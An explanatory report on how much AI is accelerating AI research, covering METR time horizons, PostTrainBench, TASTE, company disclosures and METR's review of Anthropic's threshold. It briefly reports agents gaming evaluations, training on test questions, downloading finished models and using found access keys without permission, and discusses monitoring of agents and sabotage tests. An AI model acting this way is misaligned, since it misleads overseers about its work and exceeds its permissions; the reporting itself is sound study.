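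Longer tasks are expensive to use in tests because somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online post, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had avoided much of this expense by estimating how long tasks take people. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, says it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR also counts only successful attempts when it calculates a task's length, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%.

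Some AI systems also cheat by finding ways to get a good score without doing the task, so METR searches the records of each attempt for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious ones. The software around the model also affects the results, though usually less than on ARC-AGI-3. When METR moved its original tasks to a new testing system, its estimate for OpenAI's model o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78.

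These problems matter most to anyone trying to show that a model is not dangerous. A company can rule out an ability if its model fails easy tests of it. Once the model passes, the company can't say how far the ability extends until it has harder tests. Anthropic was nearing this point in testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do entry-level AI research.

### Extrapolating to a working month

Kwa and colleagues counted a working month as 167 hours, about 6.2 times METR's latest figure of 27 hours. Reaching it would take log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that is about 9.5 months, which leads to September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it is about 18 months, which leads to mid-2028. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the slower rate now gives a date at the early end of their range.

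The starting point matters as much as the rate. The first and last rows of this table show what happens if the 27 hours is wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated:

| Time horizon in November 2026 | Time to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Time to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |
| 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |

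All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once that share was large. METR's November report still shows growth of about tenfold a year, so any slowdown had not yet brought the pace down to the old rate. The doubling time could also get shorter still if AI starts to speed up AI research substantially.

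The calculation is also based on a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it is now around five and a half hours and would take about 18 months to reach a working month at the recent rate. Someone who wants to hand over a month of work with an 80% chance of success would therefore have to wait almost twice as long.

Most important, the calculation covers only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and an automatic check. A month of a researcher's job also includes talking to colleagues, finding out what they need, and abandoning a plan when it stops making sense. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *The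 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

There is some evidence that the gap is in AI's level of ability, not its rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the task was new or the situation kept changing. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. If that is still true, AI is a roughly constant number of doublings behind on messy work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so they are a poor guide to work where people disagree about what a good result is. Naam also reports that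 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did, which suggests the gap has been widening in real work.

### RE-Bench and PostTrainBench

RE-Bench, another METR test, compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research. In each of its seven difficult engineering problems, the expert or agent tries to get the best result possible, for instance by making a program run faster on a specialised chip. When Wijk and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts made better use of extra time, scoring slightly higher than the best agent with eight hours and twice as high when each had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

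Those first results suggested that AI was quick but ran out of useful things to try. The seven problems later became part of METR's time-horizon tasks, where an AI agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. In November 2026 METR reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers a larger part of building a model. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a model that can continue a piece of text into a useful assistant. An AI agent gets a small model that has not been post-trained, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one powerful chip. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original developers' post-trained versions.

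By November the gap was smaller, at least for one of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores, among others:

| Who did the post-training | Average of seven benchmarks | Using software tools correctly | Answering open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
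| Alibaba | 44.8% | 84.0% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached about four fifths of Alibaba's average, whereas the best agent in March reached less than half of the developers' average. The comparison is rough because the March figures cover several small models. Sol's November figure may also understate what AI could do at the end of 2026, since OpenAI had already released the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

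Results differed greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Alibaba at teaching the model to use software tools, where an answer is right or wrong, but did far worse at teaching it to handle open-ended requests. An agent has the advantage of specialising its model for one benchmark at a time, while Alibaba had to make a single version that was good at everything. But Alibaba could use many more people and chips.

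Some agents also cheated. They trained their models on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training their own, or found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. Undetected cheating inflates a score. In real research, it could also lead a company to believe that a useless method worked, for example if an agent had secretly trained a model on the test questions.

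Even a perfect score on PostTrainBench, achieved without cheating, would leave a lot of AI research untested. The agent doesn't have to decide that post-training needs improvement, choose the benchmark, or ask whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile.

### Judging which research is worth doing

The experts Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 often expected that coming up with good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

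At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, by the paper's estimate. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and after keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, and with so few pairs a score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

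TASTE measures agreement with a group of researchers, who could be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. This is a weak defence of the current models' scores, though, because the test includes only cases where the researchers saw a clear difference, and a model with better judgement would probably still agree with them on most of those.

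METR has tried other tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

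Another measurement suggests the opposite. Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by a model. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. The two findings are compatible because choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. Midway through a session, the goal is already fixed and recent results suggest what to try. AI could therefore take over many of the small decisions in research while people still make the large ones.

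Judgement also matters in programming, where AI is strongest. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test, AI tries to fix problems in real open-source software, and automated tests check the changes. In a March 2026 study, METR asked whether the people who maintain such software would accept the changes. According to METR's *Notes*, they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. A change can fix the reported problem but still be difficult for others to read, or make the next change harder.

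If a model's code passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, the model has produced usable code only 40% of the time. METR notes that better instructions or human feedback might have made some of the rejected changes acceptable, and that it is a mistake to treat test scores as a direct measure of usefulness. The study also predates the newest models. Still, the amount of code that AI writes, which companies often report, can rise much faster than the amount of work it saves.

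### Discoveries in the public record

Tests are artificial, so another approach is to look for AI's effect on real discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made such discoveries more frequent. These records are useful because nobody designed them to test AI and some go back decades.

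Progress in mathematics has since been an extremely clear signal. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's internal models.

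On one day in October, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each success took on average about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. It very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than searching for a case that disproved a conjecture.

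This is strong evidence that AI has become much better at mathematics. It is weaker evidence that AI is improving AI, partly because the number of discoveries depends on how people use a model as well as on how good it is. Suppose a model can solve 9% of the open problems people give it, and never improves. If they give it 4,000 problems one month and 400 the next, it will solve about 360 and then 36, so there will be a burst of discoveries followed by a collapse. The supply of famous open problems is also limited, so the count could fall even while models kept improving.

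The discoveries also have to help with building AI before there is any feedback, and few theorems do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discusses OpenAI's results in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), knew of no direct practical implications and did not expect anyone to use the new method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, any time soon. He does expect practical uses once mathematicians understand the ideas, but that would take time, and only some of the uses would be in AI.

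Better mathematical results also don't show how the models improved. People may have found better training methods or bought more chips. If AI helped develop the training methods, that help is the evidence of self-improvement, and the theorems are at most a result of it. Ideas about training can also be harder to test than proofs, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a way to train a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

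The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so every new record is a small improvement in how people build AI. In April 2026 METR sorted the contributions by whether people or AI agents made them. If the agents' share rose and record times also began to fall faster, that would be better evidence of self-improvement than an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a method that speeds up training for a small model may not work on a large one, and companies seldom publish the methods that work on large models.

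## What AI companies report about automating their own research

AI companies seldom publish their best training methods, but in 2026 three leading companies published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic and OpenAI described rapid change. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, but in November one of its leaders called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Each company collected its own figures and chose what to count, so the numbers are hard to compare.

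### Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and is probably too low because the tracing misses some lines.

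Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere the essay compares the same quarter with 2021 to 2025. An eightfold rise over that baseline would be a larger increase, because code per person was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

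Some of the essay's other evidence is closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how slow the program was to begin with, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

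Staff also give Claude open-ended problems, such as finding out why thousands of training jobs keep crashing. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged the results, and it might miss the same mistakes.

The essay describes how Anthropic compared Claude's next steps in research with those of its staff. Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, and the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of them. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

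In September Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It graded the research with a scheme from Epoch AI, which Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed to track automation. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* ("Claude now 'leads' 26% of Anthropic's AI research, with 30,000 agents at work and self-improvement still not achieved"). AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of tasks, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

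Supervision is becoming harder as the agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some employees now build tools to keep track of agents, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

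### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives a similar measure. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they ran for less time in total than people worked. Anthropic's six-to-one ratio covers its whole company, so the two figures do not show that Anthropic uses agents twice as much in research.

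The 3.1 workdays measure how long OpenAI's agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nonetheless described the figure as "research output".

Usage was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

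The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. It also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's scheme and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

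OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

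### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind found that its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI was writing 50% of new code at Google earlier in the year. By October, AI was writing most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

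In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### What eight times as much code implies

A researcher who produces eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original work on time horizons, tried to calculate how much Anthropic's figure would imply. He started with a standard formula from economics:

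research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so N stays the same. If C is eight times as large, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. If researchers spent half their time coding, β is 1/2 and output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

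The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. The gain would be about 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The result depends much less on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it does so badly, researchers should have moved most of their time out of coding, and they could produce eight times as much code only by coding extremely fast. If it does so well, they should now be coding nearly all the time, and a smaller increase in coding speed would be enough. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a higher value means that code is a better substitute:

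| Elasticity | Increase in coding speed | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Kwa also needs to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research falls to about 2.1.

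People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. In his model, researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but in practice some may write more code because AI has made it fun.

Kwa's central estimate, which allows for these problems, is that AI agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive through coding alone. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he puts too much weight on one number. Rush suggests the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it might be of very little use. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, which by Kwa's formula would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive.

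Kwa's best reply is that most of the growth came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times by mid-2026. He doubts that the newer models write much wordier code than the ones they replaced. But he accepts that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated, so the later growth could also overstate the gain.

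### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most code that people write only because it has become easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

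METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason for doubting such estimates. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, then compared how long the tasks took. The developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20%, but on average it had increased it by about 20%.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their actual gain would be about 2.7-fold instead of fourfold, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff, and the trial used the far weaker tools of early 2025. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, but it is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down.

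By 2026, developers were so unwilling to give up AI that it was no longer practical for METR to repeat the randomised trial with newer tools. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an average gain of about twofold. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI helps, but they may prefer it because it makes their work more pleasant. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial with the remaining volunteers will underestimate the benefit.

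METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review of the company's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

### Whether the companies' accounts are compatible

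Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also requires computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in progress equals the speedup in researchers raised to the power of 0.55. If researchers became 2.8 times as fast and computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would require researchers to be 3.5 times as fast.

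Other estimates are very different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to be about five times as fast for progress to double. Anthropic estimated that doubling would require a gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research finds Anthropic's estimate very hard to believe. Under a formula like Greenblatt's, making researchers four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1 with his figures, 1.8 with Redwood Research's and 1.3 with Anthropic's.

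AI could therefore write most of Google's code without speeding up the company's progress much. A small acceleration might be hard to see in an index that varies from model to model. OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures on code, experiments and agents.

The 88% at Google and the 26% at Anthropic are also compatible. Suppose an engineer asks for a faster way to load training data, and AI designs, writes and tests it while the engineer supervises. By Anthropic's measure, AI led the task. Google DeepMind would probably still count it among the 88% of changes that needed a person, because the engineer steered the work.

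Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his company's October report. He may have meant gains that came later, or more frequent releases, which can divide the same amount of progress into smaller steps. Or AI's help may have been offsetting the growing difficulty of research. In a hypothetical case where improvements now take 1.5 times as much work to find and AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, progress would look steady. AI would still be a major factor, because progress would have slowed without it.

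All the accounts can therefore be true, but only if the speed-up at Google DeepMind was small or had just begun. Its index comes closest of these measures to detecting faster progress, which is what a warning sign needs to do. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the way people do research has changed.

### Measures that would tell outsiders more

In March 2026, before most of these figures appeared, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Five rely on experiments or tests. Companies already publish results for two of these five, AI's skill at research tasks and its tendency to misbehave. The other three are randomised comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; checks on whether monitoring would catch an AI instructed to sabotage research; and the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

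The other nine depend mostly on information from inside the companies, which have published parts of it:

| Proposed measure | What has appeared in public |
|---|---|
| Staff's views of how much AI helps | Anthropic's poll of 130 employees |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Only indirect evidence, such as the small share of OpenAI's agent output that goes to planning |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI reports what its agents do, but not how people divide their hours |
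| Defects in AI's work | Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Accounts of some incidents, and the share of agents' actions that Anthropic's monitoring blocked |
| Number and performance of researchers | Partial figures, such as Anthropic's falling share of junior technical hires |
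| How a company divides its computing power | Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of July |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Outside estimates, such as Ho and Whitfill's two thirds |
| What AI may do without human approval | Apparently no regular figures |

Some of the published figures need more context than the companies have given. In August, Anthropic's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions, or more than 21,000 out of over a billion. Yang points out that this is not the rate of mistakes or dangerous behaviour. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitoring misses a lot. The sabotage tests proposed by Chan and colleagues would help to show which is true.

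Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also contained more defects, a company would have much more reason for concern than if only one of these had changed.

In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They want leading laboratories to track it in a standard form, and suggest combining it with time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They propose reassessing plans when more than half of AI research is automated, but Anthropic's September figures show why that threshold would need a stricter definition. The share was 26%, well below the threshold, if AI has to lead the work, but over 90% if it only has to collaborate.

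### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to conceal

All three companies sell AI that writes code, so evidence that it speeds up their own research is good advertising. That evidence can also attract staff and investors, and the statement about Anthropic's acceleration threshold that Cotra discusses appeared in a stock-market filing. Companies can choose which results to publish, and Chan and colleagues expect those with good test results to share them and those with poor results to leave them out or report them selectively.

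But the same evidence can alarm the public or lead to new regulation, and details can help competitors. Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its redactions in METR's assessment of the company. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. Each laboratory may be reluctant to measure or disclose its automation if its rivals do not, even if all would benefit from shared information. They suggest sharing it through an industry agreement or a government arrangement. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive measures confidentially, or governments could publish industry-wide totals.

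OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. This would make it harder for a company to stop reporting when the figures became inconvenient. Companies could still choose flattering definitions, so outsiders would also need to check how they counted. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and wants them to monitor figures like these.

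For now, the most believable figures go against a company's commercial interest. OpenAI sells agents, so it had little to gain from disclosing that people had to step in during most of the agents' longer successful tasks. Google DeepMind's steady index also does little to promote its coding tools, though it may reassure legislators. Trends within one company are more reliable than comparisons between companies. For example, if Anthropic's method overstates the share of AI-led research by the same factor every month, the growth rate will still be right.

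### Preparing for a slowdown

Anthropic argued in its June essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It thought AI would probably do more and more of the research while people continued to set the direction. It considered a stall unlikely and fully automated self-improvement possible. It also argued that AI might greatly accelerate progress even without good judgement about research, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

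Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which company led. The essay announced research into ways of verifying a pause, and talks with governments, researchers and other companies. It did not give a level of automation at which a pause should begin.

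OpenAI's September figures show one difficulty in designing such an agreement. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. But researchers used the freed chips for other projects, which offset about 85% of the fall. An agreement that restricted only the most dangerous models could therefore leave most of a company's research running, including research that would help it build the next such model.

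## Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic is so far the only company whose self-improvement threshold an outside organisation has checked against internal data. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company's models were improving. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In November METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July.

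### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for the results to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

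If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, every one of them would still have chosen that answer. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees write in any percentage.

Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, but Anthropic had sent them only to people whose answers were worrying. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their responses were a main input to the decision about the threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect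 to see".

METR's more basic objection was that showing AI can't replace the research staff doesn't show that the danger is low. An AI that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could still speed up progress enormously, even if people had to choose the overall direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Public use cannot provide the same reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally.

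### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than anything the company had released. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly either, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

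A company can cross Anthropic's threshold either by having AI that could replace its research staff or by seeing AI dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic tested for the first with CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of technical problems that the company has already solved. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of the problems and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Even that score would be indirect evidence, because CoBench doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on.

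Acceleration was a much closer call. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. That version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

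The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it gave readers no idea how close the company was to its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic considers a doubling only a potential early warning. Mowshowitz quotes its description of the danger that worries it most, a feedback loop that produces "something like a 10³–10¹⁰× effective scaleup within a year". A doubled pace is much slower than that. At the ninefold yearly gain in the company's own example, a thousandfold gain would take a little over three years and a ten-billionfold gain about ten and a half.

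This helps explain how METR could reach two conclusions that seem to conflict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it had made more than seven months' worth of progress at that old pace before the public learned of METR's doubts.

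### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document on the same day, about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

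Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a good result. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates differ considerably depending on the method:

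| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress in one year, in months at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24, though 16 or 36 would not be surprising |

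The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the harder question of how to turn test results into a single scale. A rise from 40% to 60% on a test may be a bigger or smaller advance than a rise from 80% to 90%, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether Anthropic's pace has doubled or barely changed.

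METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

The interviews support the same conclusion but do not prove it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

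AI was mostly helping people do research, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers did tell METR about "signs of life", early indications that it might do so soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

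### Evidence that the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

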